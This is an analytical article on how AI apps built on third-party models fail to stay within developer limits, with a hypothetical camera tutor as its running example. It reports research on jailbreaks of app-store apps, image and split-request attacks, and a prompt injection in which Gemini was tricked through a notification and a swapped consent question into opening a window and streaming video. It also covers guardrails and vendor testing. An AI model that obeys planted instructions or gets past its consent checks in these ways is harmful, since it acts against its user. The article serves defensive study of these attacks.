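Most companies that offer an AI app use a model trained by another company, such as OpenAI or Google, and write a system prompt for it in ordinary language.

A hypothetical science tutor app could look at a student's homework through the phone's camera. Its developer might give it a persona (a patient teacher with a name), a task (explaining the problem in view) and limits (nothing outside school science). The developer could also add tools, such as web search or a calendar for revision sessions, and a memory that stores facts about the student between calls. Tools and memory need some software, but the system prompt usually explains when to use them.

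The limits a developer writes into an app's prompt make a language model less likely to use some of its abilities, but they don't remove those abilities. The limits hold against a student who asks for something else only if training has taught the model to rank the developer's text above the student's words and above anything it reads on a page or hears in the room. This ranking is imperfect. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can give too much internal weight to a user's request that conflicts with its system prompt.

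### Inside the app stores

In *Beyond Jailbreak*, presented at the network-security conference NDSS 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined how well such limits work in practice. They gathered descriptions of 807,207 apps from four platforms: OpenAI's GPTs store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Poe, which lets developers choose among other companies' models. They then tested the 50 most popular apps on each platform, except for one that was no longer available, for a total of 199. The apps handled mostly typed requests and the data dates from 2024, so the results are relevant to video-call assistants only for what they show about how developers build apps.

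The researchers distinguished three ways in which an app can fail to stay within its boundaries:

- **Capability downgrade:** misleading input makes the app do its own job badly. For example, hidden text in a CV leads a recruitment tool to recommend a weak candidate.
- **Capability upgrade:** the app does jobs that its developer never intended. In early 2025, users got the translation feature of the social network Rednote to carry out unrelated tasks.
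- **Capability jailbreak:** the app gets past both the developer's limits and the model's own safety rules.

The upgrade test used tasks from 20 categories, such as law, travel and programming, and counted an app as affected if it could do tasks from at least 15. The jailbreak test used a malicious request, first made plainly and then with five published techniques. An app passed only if it refused three times in a row. GPT-4o judged the answers, and human reviewers agreed with 283 of 300 of its decisions. The downgrade test used six open models instead of the apps.

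The study's main percentages have different denominators.

| Finding | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt set no functional limits | 43.41% (about 4,850) | 11,176 AgentBuilder apps with public prompts |
| The app did tasks from at least 15 categories | 144 (72.36%) | 199 popular apps |
| The app carried out at least one malicious task | 178 (89.45%) | 199 popular apps |
| It did so without any adversarial wording | 17 (8.54%) | 199 popular apps |
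| Misleading text led to a wrong answer | 23.94–35.59%, by model | 2,790 pairs of test inputs per model |

A single successful jailbreak counted as a failure, and an app that kept refusing faced at least 15 adversarial attempts, so the 178 apps may not have failed often. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 79% of apps would fail at least once in 15 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also chose techniques that could already defeat the underlying models. The result therefore shows that developers' prompts rarely stop a jailbreak that works on the model itself, but not whether those prompts make a model easier or harder to jailbreak.

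The model seems to matter more than the app. All the apps in the GPTs store ran on the same model and had similar weaknesses. Of the 50 apps, 46 gave way to at least one of the five techniques, but 60% gave way to only one.

The 17 apps that needed no adversarial wording are more worrying, because their prompts may have caused the failures. Thirteen were on Coze and four on Poe. The researchers suspected that some developers had inadvertently written rules that work like a jailbreak, such as a rule against ever refusing a user. When the researchers put such a rule in their own app, it could override the model's restrictions. But they had not seen all 17 apps' prompts, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

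An earlier survey, *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024), confirmed that 616 apps could carry out malicious tasks, but it found them by searching suspicious apps for keywords, so the number is weak evidence about ordinary apps.

#### What limits in a prompt achieved

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better prompts help. They built two apps on each platform, one from a public prompt with no restrictions and one from a version of that prompt with explicit limits. The apps with limits performed 5.3% to 80% fewer out-of-scope tasks, depending on the platform and the model. The largest reduction was on AgentBuilder, where the app without limits did 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task and the app with limits did three. The same limits were much less effective on Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model.

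This is good evidence that a few sentences can keep an app closer to its job. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the figures cover out-of-scope tasks, most of which are harmless, such as a tutor planning a holiday. The 43.41% figure is also limited because it comes from one platform's public prompts. Most of the 199 tested apps kept their prompts private, so nobody can tell from these data whether the apps without limits were the ones that failed.

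Some apps resisted out-of-scope tasks because they followed a fixed routine. One was an IQ test that asked every user the same ten questions, and another produced a picture whatever the user typed. Apps that asked the model to check whether a question was on topic did less well, since users could often persuade it to let off-topic questions through. A video-call assistant can hardly follow a fixed routine, because people ask it about whatever they happen to see.

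### Training a model to rank instructions

If written limits depend on how a model ranks instructions, its developers can try to train that ranking directly. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's early method, which ranks the developer's system prompt first, the user's messages second, and text from tools such as web search last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction when it is compatible with those above it. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if asked, but it shouldn't obey an order to sell a car for a dollar.

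For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the ranks and trained the model to fulfill the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy given only ordinary training. The model trained on the ranking was more robust on every main test, by up to 63%. It was also up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack that were not in the new data, including jailbreaks. Only explaining the ranking in a system prompt worked far less well, though adding that explanation to the trained model sometimes helped further.

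The jailbreak result may not reflect better ranking of instructions. Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the highest rank, so perfect ranking would not have led the model to disregard it. The training may instead have made the model more likely to refuse anything that resembles an attack. This would fit their finding that the trained model more often refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

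Researchers also disagree over whether ranking instructions is the right remedy for jailbreaks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a user's attempt to override a higher instruction to be safe. Wallace and colleagues point out that a jailbreak often contradicts nothing the developer wrote, which seems closer to what happens in most apps. A tutoring app's prompt probably doesn't mention weapons, so a refusal to discuss them has to come from the model's safety fine-tuning. Ranking should help more with enforcing the developer's own limits and resisting instructions planted by strangers.

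Later methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for resolving a conflict between instructions correctly instead of giving it an answer to copy. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used a language model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt, and trained a model to reason about which to follow. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent training set from OpenAI. Training GPT-5-Mini on it, with new attacks generated during training, raised the model's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on general safety tests.

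#### Labels that a camera can't supply

Ranking instructions by source is only useful if the model knows where each one came from. In typed chat, the app wraps every message in markers that identify it as the developer's, the user's or a tool's. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge these markers so that text from a tool appears to have a higher rank. The paper therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

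On a video call, the app can label a whole frame as coming from the user's camera, but it can't separately label each piece of writing in the frame. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* reports that current models learn fewer than five ranks of instruction priority, and it is unclear whether they can handle more. A call could easily need more if the app had to distinguish the user's voice from a television, and a handwritten card from a street sign.

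Even perfect labels would leave a difficulty. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently an instruction or mere data, because its role depends on the context. A worksheet, for example, consists almost entirely of instructions, and a tutor that ignored them would be useless. The tutor has to follow an instruction to find the mass of a gas but disregard one meant to change the tutor's rules.

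### Ranking with pictures and speech

Wallace and colleagues trained and tested only with text, and left images and audio to later work. However, the system prompt they used for comparison ranked instructions in images or audio below the user's messages. That ranking makes sense for a typed chat with an attached recording, but a voice assistant can't adopt it unchanged because the user's own requests arrive as audio.

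Models already tend to give text in pictures less weight than typed text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a test of six models on 21 pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as "write about a cat" and "write about a dog". When the models received only one instruction, they nearly always followed it, whether it was typed or in a picture. When they received both, one typed and one in a picture, they were between two times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi K2.6) as likely to follow the typed one.

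This preference would do little to stop a caller who holds up a card, because the caller normally asks aloud for the same thing that is written on it, so the model has no conflict to resolve. The test also had no system prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model would follow a developer's limits over writing in a picture.

Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) tested that more directly in *Seeing Through Conflicts*. They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on 7,192 examples, half of which contained a conflict between the system prompt and the user's request. The conflicts were over simple matters, such as whether to answer in exactly three paragraphs, and a program could check each answer. One version of the data presented the user's request as typed text, another presented it as a picture of the same text, and a third mixed the two.

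The researchers then tried attacks with harmful requests, which the training data didn't contain. They used FigStep's images of text and a harder attack that splits the request between the image and the typed text. The table shows the attacks' success rates. All the trained models also had the safety system prompt.

| Version | FigStep, 4B model | Split request, 4B | FigStep, 8B model | Split request, 8B |
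|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.0% | 29.0% | 4.2% | 13.2% |
| Safety system prompt only | 13.8% | 27.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| Trained on text | 9.8% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Trained on pictures | 8.5% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Trained on both | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The system prompt helped against plain writing in a picture but barely affected the split requests. Training on text alone partly carried over to pictures, and including pictures generally helped more. But when Sansoterra and colleagues trained the smaller model only on pictures whose requests agreed with the system prompt, split requests still worked 22.6% of the time, so the model apparently also needed training on resolving conflicts between the two.

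The benefit also held when the attacker had three attempts per request. The split attack then worked on 38.6% of requests to the original 8B model, 20.4% with the system prompt and 7.0% after mixed training. A third attack, which also mirrored the writing, gave erratic results. On the 8B model, it worked more often after mixed training (15.3%) than with the system prompt alone (10.6%). This is partly because these rates exclude pictures that the model failed to decode, and the trained model failed to decode far fewer.

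Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for calls. The training pictures contained clean black text in one font, which is much easier to read than a student's handwritten page. The automated judge's ratings also matched people's on only 80% of a sample of answers, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful only if it got the highest of five scores. In some failures, the model's reasoning correctly described the conflict, but the model still gave the harmful answer.

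Neither picture study tested speech. An assistant that transcribes speech first can pass the words on as an ordinary user message, so the ranking of instructions learnt from text should apply. The result is harder to predict when a model processes sound directly. Qwen2.5-Omni refused spoken and typed requests in much the same way, which suggests that its ranking might also apply to speech, but refusing a harmful request is a different skill from deciding whose instruction takes priority.

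### From a bad answer to an action

Once an assistant has tools, a jailbreak can cause an action as well as a bad answer, and who the attacker is matters a great deal. A student who tricks the tutor into adding an event to the student's own calendar gains nothing. A jailbreak by the user is much more serious when the tools can reach something the user has no right to access, such as another customer's records.

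Companies that answer their phones with AI agents face this risk. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Willie Zhang's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, describes an open-source tool for testing such agents. The tool places a phone call, speaks an attack scenario in a synthetic voice, transcribes the reply and searches the transcript for signs of success. Zhang's questions include whether an agent will read out its system prompt or disclose information about other callers. The abstract shows that testers can automate attacks on a live phone line, but it doesn't report how often the attacks succeed. The method is closer to a video call than a test with uploaded files is, because every request has to get through the phone line and speech recognition.

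An attack on Gemini's voice assistant is a fuller example, although it was a prompt injection by a stranger and not a jailbreak by the user. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how SafeBreach researchers sent a phone an ordinary message containing instructions, which entered the conversation when the user asked Gemini to read out new notifications. This alone let the attacker change what Gemini said, for example by making it announce a false message from one of the user's contacts.

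Getting Gemini to use a tool was harder because Google had added a protection after earlier research. SafeBreach inferred from trial and error that the protection checked whether the user had said yes to a question Gemini had just asked. The researchers got around it by making the system record a different question from the one the user heard or understood. The user said yes to something harmless, and the system treated this as consent to the attacker's action.

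In demonstrations, the attack opened a motorised window and started a video stream from the victim's phone. It also changed Gemini's long-term memory and set up a daily task that read the user's recent messages. The memory changes are especially troubling because they outlast the conversation and could affect the user's other devices, since the memory belongs to the whole account.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier had stopped the attacks. The company sells security testing and gives no success rates beyond its demonstrations. Even so, the case shows why a spoken yes is weak protection. A driver can't see the screen, and the assistant has no way to check how the user understood the question. Text seen through a camera could serve the same purpose as the notification if the assistant had access to tools during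 a video call, though SafeBreach did not test this.

Developers sometimes give apps tools without realising it. Zhang and colleagues found 258 AgentBuilder apps connected to Baidu's map service, including one for divorce advice, and judged that 117 of them did not need it. The platform had probably added it by default. Map access is fairly harmless, but a default connection to email or payments would be a serious risk, and the developer might never think to limit it.

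### Two prompts for a camera tutor

The science tutor shows what a better prompt could change. The table compares two invented versions.

| | Vague version | Well-bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A cheerful friend who always helps | A patient teacher who sometimes declines |
| Task | Help with whatever the student shows | Explain school science problems |
| Writing in view | No rule | Treat it as an exercise, never as a change to the rules |
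| Unclear purpose | No rule | Ask what the student is working on |
| Tools | All the platform's defaults | Web search only |
| Memory | Anything the student mentions | The course and the topics covered |

The second version would probably fix several faults. It removes the promise to always help. That promise puts helpfulness in conflict with safety and resembles the rules that Zhang and colleagues suspected were in the 17 worst apps. The narrower task should reduce out-of-scope answers, as explicit limits did on AgentBuilder. The rule about writing might stop some simple typographic prompts, as a video-aware system prompt did in the laboratory.

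A clearer prompt does not necessarily make the model better at recognising danger. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on 13 models with typed requests. They wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the most detailed also gave a default for doubtful cases.

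The researchers separated a model's judgement from its general willingness to refuse. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that it refuses and $F$ the share of safe ones, then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily. The last two columns below convert the average values back into refusal rates, so they illustrate a typical model and are not measured results.

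| System prompt | $d'$ | $c$ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with a default | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

Clearer prompts made models refuse more requests of every kind, but $d'$ hardly changed. The differences between models were far larger than those between prompts. The tutor's developer may therefore improve safety more by choosing a better model than by rewriting the prompt.

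The study may underestimate what a good prompt can do, because it counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse. Prompts that prioritized clarification raised the share of responses asking for clarification from 32.3% to 47.4%, and for a tutor that is often the best response. The evidence for the newest models is also limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on at most 30 requests each, and a human rater agreed with the automated labels on only 69% of a sample of those models' responses.

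The hardest requests for the tutor to handle are those within its subject. For example, a student might point the camera at two cleaning products and ask what gas they would produce together. The answer might prevent an accident, but someone who wanted to make the gas could ask in the same words. Limiting the tutor to school science doesn't help, because this is a reasonable chemistry question, and requiring it to ask about the purpose only helps if the user answers honestly.

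A prompt also can't guarantee that the model will obey it. A tutor told not to use the calendar may still do so if a user persists or the tutor encounters a planted instruction. If the developer disconnects the calendar, the tutor can't change it even after a successful jailbreak.

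## Trials of defences

Disconnecting a tool limits only what a jailbroken assistant can do, so developers can add guardrails to control what it says. A guardrail doesn't take part in the conversation, so a story that gets the assistant to comply may not affect the guardrail in the same way. But guardrails can miss harmful requests and block harmless ones.

### Checking a call as it happens

On a call, a text guardrail checks a transcript. A camera guardrail can classify each frame or, like TaCo-Guard, extract any writing in the frame and check it as text. Checking frames one at a time isn't enough for video, because SceneJail usually got past such a filter by spreading a request over several frames.

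Separate checks also miss harm that exists only in a combination of inputs. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of someone on a rooftop with the words "I want to fly". Neither is alarming alone, but together they may suggest suicide. The paper's guardrail, OmniGuard, is a single model that takes text, pictures, video and sound, so it can in principle judge the combination.

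A guardrail can check a spoken request before the model answers or while the model is writing. Checking the answer is harder, because a live assistant starts talking before it has finished writing. Suppose the guardrail checks the answer in pieces that each last $L$ seconds when spoken, the model writes $g$ times as fast as the assistant talks, and each check takes $c$ seconds. The verdict on the first piece then arrives after

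$$t=\frac{L}{g}+c$$

seconds. With two-second pieces, half-second checks and a model that writes four times as fast as speech, $t$ is one second. If the app holds back the speech until the verdict, the caller waits an extra second for the answer to begin. If the app plays the speech immediately, the caller may hear up to a second of harmful speech at the start. Later pieces are less of a problem, because the model is soon far enough ahead of the voice for the guardrail to check each piece before the caller hears it.

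That advantage disappears when a model writes only as fast as it talks, as the academic assistant ROMA roughly does. Then $t$ is 2.5 seconds, and an app that doesn't hold back speech could let through 2.5 seconds of harmful speech at any point in the answer. Shorter pieces reduce $t$ but give the guardrail less to judge. Deeper safety training, which teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, could help without adding a delay.

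OpenAI's live checks can interrupt a GPT-Live response, which suggests that callers hear some speech before the checks finish. The system card gives no figures for how long the checks take or how much harmful speech reaches callers.

### One guardrail for every kind of input

Zhu and colleagues trained OmniGuard on more than 210,000 examples of text, pictures, video, sound, and text with pictures, each labelled safe or unsafe. Larger AI models wrote an explanation for every label. OmniGuard learned to give a verdict, identify the type of violation and explain its decision. The researchers built versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters from the open Qwen2.5-Omni models and tested them on 15 benchmarks.

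They reported accuracy and an F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where recall, $R$, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags, and precision, $P$, is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The table gives averages over the test sets for each kind of input.

| Input | OmniGuard-7B: F1 | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained as a guardrail: F1 | Accuracy | GPT-4o: F1 | Accuracy |
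|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77% | 88% | 67% | 75% | 70% | 82% |
| Pictures | 75% | 80% | 56% | 69% | 66% | 76% |
| Video | 81% | 86% | 66% | 74% | 67% | 80% |
| Sound | 66% | 82% | 55% | 57% | 60% | 76% |

OmniGuard beat both of the other models on every kind of input. (The paper's text and its table disagree on which version was better with pictures, but the two differ by less than half a point.)

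The F1 score is more informative than accuracy. An older guardrail, Llama Guard 3 Vision, labelled every picture in these tests safe. Its average accuracy was still 64%, because most of the pictures were safe, but its F1 score was zero. Its makers designed it for conversations that include pictures, so testing it on pictures alone was unfair.

OmniGuard-7B's average for sound combines a score of 88% on typed requests read out by a speech synthesiser with one of only 44% on MuTox, a collection of audio labelled for toxicity. The guardrail's training data included speech made with the same kind of synthesis, so the 88% probably overestimates how well it would handle callers' voices.

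Training OmniGuard to explain its verdicts raised its F1 scores by one or two points compared with training on the labels alone. Generating the explanations adds a delay, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. For single inputs, the gain is hardly worth a longer pause on a call. The case for explanations is stronger with combined inputs, where training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the untrained model on two of three test sets.

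Another experiment left one kind of input out of the training data at a time. Accuracy averaged 84.1% on the kinds of input in the training data and 81.2% on the missing kind. This suggests a guardrail can apply what it learned from one kind of input to another. But the main experiments all used fixed test sets, so no attacker could study OmniGuard's verdicts and adjust a request to get past it.

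### A harder test

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested OmniGuard and 14 other models in *Omni-UBench*. They combined 37 existing datasets into a benchmark of 183,977 samples, of which 22% are harmless and more than half are jailbreaks. Seven of the models were general-purpose and were simply asked to act as guardrails, while the other eight had special training.

The next table shows the share of harmful requests that three of the models caught. MiMo-V2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had the best overall score.

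| Kind of input | OmniGuard-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Average of all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86% | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| Sound | 95% | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Picture | 93% | 95% | 96% | 89% |
| Video | 26% | 31% | 65% | 42% |
| Text and picture | 44% | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| Text and video | 53% | 86% | 79% | 76% |
| Text, video and sound | 87% | 96% | 92% | 93% |

OmniGuard caught only about a quarter of the harmful requests in video alone, although its training included video. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, another specialised guardrail, caught 8%. (The paper's text swaps these two figures.) OmniGuard's good video scores in its own paper therefore didn't extend to unfamiliar videos.

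Wang and colleagues conclude that video is the hardest input to check. This may not hold for calls, because the models caught nearly everything when video came with text and sound (last row of the table). The extra inputs may have made the harm easier to recognise. A caller who asks aloud for something harmful would give the guardrail similar help, but one who holds up the request on a card and asks for help with "this" might not.

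Some failures didn't depend on video. On the SIUO test, which pairs pictures and questions that are harmless separately but harmful together, the models caught 39% of cases on average, and OmniGuard-7B caught 8%. The models also caught fewer than half of the requests that attackers had disguised with a cipher.

#### Alarms over nothing

The benchmark also measures false alarms. It includes ordinary harmless questions, as well as harmless pictures, recordings and videos paired with instructions that often accompany jailbreaks, such as requests for detailed steps.

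| Harmless input | OmniGuard-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions about pictures | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Ordinary spoken questions | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Ordinary questions about video | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Picture with attack-like wording | 3% | 37% | 25% |
| Sound with attack-like wording | 2% | 15% | 7% |
| Video with attack-like wording | 8% | 59% | 13% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than half of the harmless videos that came with attack-like wording. This would be a serious fault on a video call, where people constantly ask for steps to do whatever the camera is showing. OmniGuard had few false alarms, partly because it flagged less overall, including fewer harmful requests.

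Two of the models had excellent detection rates because they flagged most inputs, even empty ones. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caught every harmful video, and a guardrail called MultiGuard caught 98%. When Wang and colleagues replaced the content with blank pictures, silence or meaningless text, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 87% of the inputs on average, and MultiGuard flagged 77%. OmniGuard, Gemini and MiMo flagged almost none.

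Training models specifically as guardrails made them better at detecting jailbreaks but also more prone to false alarms. This training raised Qwen3-Omni-30B's safety score on jailbreaks by 21 points but lowered its score for avoiding the two kinds of false alarm just described by 12 points. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the first score rose by 48 points and the second fell by 31.

Like the OmniGuard tests, Omni-UBench is limited because its attacks come from existing collections, so none were designed to beat these particular guardrails. Odysseus, a study presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, got past the filters of commercial systems.

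### A million calls

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when malicious calls are rare. Take a million calls, of which 0.1% are malicious, and a guardrail that detects 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces

$$1{,}000\times 0.95=950$$

true alerts and

$$999{,}000\times 0.01=9{,}990$$

false ones. Only about 9% of the alerts are real. Perfect detection would add just 50 true alerts, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove almost 9,000 false ones.

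OmniGuard-7B would do far worse on video. It caught 53% of harmful requests that combined text and video, and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary questions about video. At those rates, a million calls, 1,000 of them harmful, would produce 530 true alerts and 49,950 false ones. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different test sets.

The 1% false-alarm rate in the first example also applies to a whole call, but a live guardrail checks each call many times. If each of 20 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless calls would trigger at least one. To keep the whole-call rate at 1%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%.

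A second, more careful check can remove many of the false alerts. If it confirmed 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, 855 true and about 500 false alerts would remain. This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The second check also takes time, so the app must again either pause the answer or let it continue in the meantime.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the app does next. Wrongly ending 9,990 calls would be hard to defend, but offering those callers a support link might be acceptable. OpenAI's system can interrupt or end a call, but it can also steer the answer or show support resources as text.

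### Several defences at once

Developers can also combine guardrails that make different mistakes. Luo and Han (2026) tested this in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* with 19 attacks and 15 defences. The study covers only text, and each attack is limited to a single message. Some of the defences check the request, some modify it before the model receives it, and some check the finished answer.

Luo and Han first chose five strong attacks. Each had between 5 and 80 attempts per request and counted as successful if any attempt worked. They left out famous persona jailbreaks because these did worse than the plain request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, much as they had on ChatGPT's voice mode. They then measured how far each defence reduced the five attacks' success rates on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to jailbreak.

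Checking requests or answers worked much better than modifying requests. The best single check on requests reduced attack success by 80% on average, the best single check on answers by 71%, and the best single modification by 18%. This fits the earlier finding that better prompt wording does little to help a model recognise danger.

Combining defences helped, but less than one might hope. Two of the checks on requests reduced attack success by 54% and 79.9% separately. If they had missed attacks independently, the pair would have achieved roughly

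$$1-(1-0.54)(1-0.799)\approx 91\%$$

The measured reduction was 86.7%. Two checks on answers, which achieved 67% and 70.8% separately, should by the same calculation have reached about 90% together, but they reached 83.7%. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks, but the guardrails evidently tend to miss some of the same attacks.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations for developers with different priorities. The last two columns show the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the combinations blocked on two newer models. Without the combinations, neither model blocked any of these questions.

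| Defences | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness | Added delay | Blocked, GPT-5.4-mini | Blocked, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request checks, one modification, three answer checks | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Two request checks, two answer checks | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Two request checks | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 1.2% | 1.2% |

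The combinations remained effective on the newer models, where they reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. Usefulness, which another language model judged by comparing answers to ordinary requests, fell less on those models for the first two combinations. The two measures of side effects gave conflicting results for the third, which blocked the fewest dangerous-sounding questions but had the largest drop in usefulness on both newer models.

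The delays probably understate the wait on a call, because they are increases in the average time to a complete typed answer. A guardrail that needs the complete answer would make a caller wait for the model to finish writing and then for the check. The third combination suits live speech best because it only checks requests, but it can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless.

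Attackers had several attempts but didn't design their attacks around the defences. Luo and Han chose the attacks using undefended models, which they acknowledge may have excluded attacks aimed at particular defences. The reductions therefore apply to attackers who use known methods, and someone who studies the guardrails might do better.

### The same attack under another system prompt

A defence that works in a test may not work in an app with different instructions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this on seven open models, again only with text. They used three published attacks to prepare jailbreaks against each model without a special system prompt, then sent the same jailbreaks to that model under five system prompts that gave it different personalities, such as conscientious or agreeable. None of these system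 prompts mentioned safety.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, or from 1 to 29 of the 50 requests tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the personalities lowered another attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. The models refused all the same requests without a jailbreak under every prompt, so a test with plain requests would have missed the problem.

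No personality was consistently dangerous. The conscientious prompt added 56 points to the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B, but four points to another's and none to the third's. Rewording a prompt could also change the result. On Llama-2-13B, the attack worked on 14% of requests without a special prompt and 6% with the original agreeable prompt, but an average of 18% with ten paraphrases of that prompt.

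Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online, of the kind an app developer might write. A philosophy tutor prompt raised the attack success rate from 14% to 64%, while a performance engineer prompt lowered it to 4%. A company that builds a tutor on somebody else's model therefore can't assume that the model's published robustness applies to its app.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations just before it answered. The classifier predicted quite reliably whether a jailbreak would succeed, and the prompts that shifted the activations furthest towards success also had the highest success rates. This fits earlier evidence that refusal depends on a direction in the model's activations, but it doesn't prove that the shift makes the jailbreaks succeed.

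Park and colleagues propose measuring the stability of a model's resistance with

$$\text{SSI}=1-2\cdot\text{Std}_s\left(\text{ASR}_s\right)$$

where the standard deviation runs over the system prompts $s$. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look similar without a special prompt, at 88% and 90% attack success, but their stability scores are 0.88 and 0.62. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. Vicuna scored 0.98 because the attack nearly always worked.

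The attackers in this study couldn't adapt to the new system prompts. An attack optimised for one prompt may fail under another only because it was optimised for the first, and optimising it again might restore its success. The drops in success are therefore weaker evidence than the increases, which occurred without any adaptation. The study varied only the system prompt, but in a video call every new frame and turn also changes the model's input, and these changes could plausibly have a similar effect.

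### What OpenAI and Google report

Developers can test their complete systems, including safeguards that outsiders can't examine. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes tests for several voice risks, such as identifying a speaker, imitating a voice without permission and producing forbidden content. OpenAI responded with safeguards in the model and the system around it. It concluded that voice did not meaningfully increase risk in the four most serious categories it tracks. It rated persuasion borderline medium and the other three low.

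In the GPT-Live card of July 2026, OpenAI compared the new models with those behind Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult spoken prompts. One set came from users who had agreed to share their recordings. OpenAI generated the other from its safety policies and converted it into speech. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

| Subject | Users' prompts: previous model | GPT-Live-1 | Generated prompts: previous model | GPT-Live-1 |
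|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The improvement on illicit behaviour is large in both sets, but the choice of prompts favours the new model. OpenAI built the first set around cases that the old models handled badly and concentrated the second on areas where it expected them to be weak. Even a new model that was no better overall would tend to score higher on prompts chosen this way. OpenAI also points out that the scores don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

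On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did better on generated prompts but slightly worse on users' prompts, a decline that OpenAI says is not statistically significant. Users' prompts more often include long conversations and persistent attempts to steer the model, so they are probably the better guide to a real call. It's less clear how closely that test reproduced a real call, because OpenAI transcribed the recordings before generating the responses and doesn't specify in the card whether the model received the original sound.

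The card lists no camera tests. The camera mode still ran on an older model at launch, so the lower scores in the table may be more relevant to video calls.

OpenAI also had internal and external testers try to break the models in three rounds, the first before any safety training. They tested scams, childlike voices and altered audio, among other things. This is more demanding than a fixed benchmark because people can adapt to a system's defences as they test it repeatedly. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no success rates. The testers worked with the system-level safeguards switched off, so the results don't show whether an attacker could learn to avoid the live checks. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI adds monitors that can end a call and restricts people who repeatedly abuse the service.

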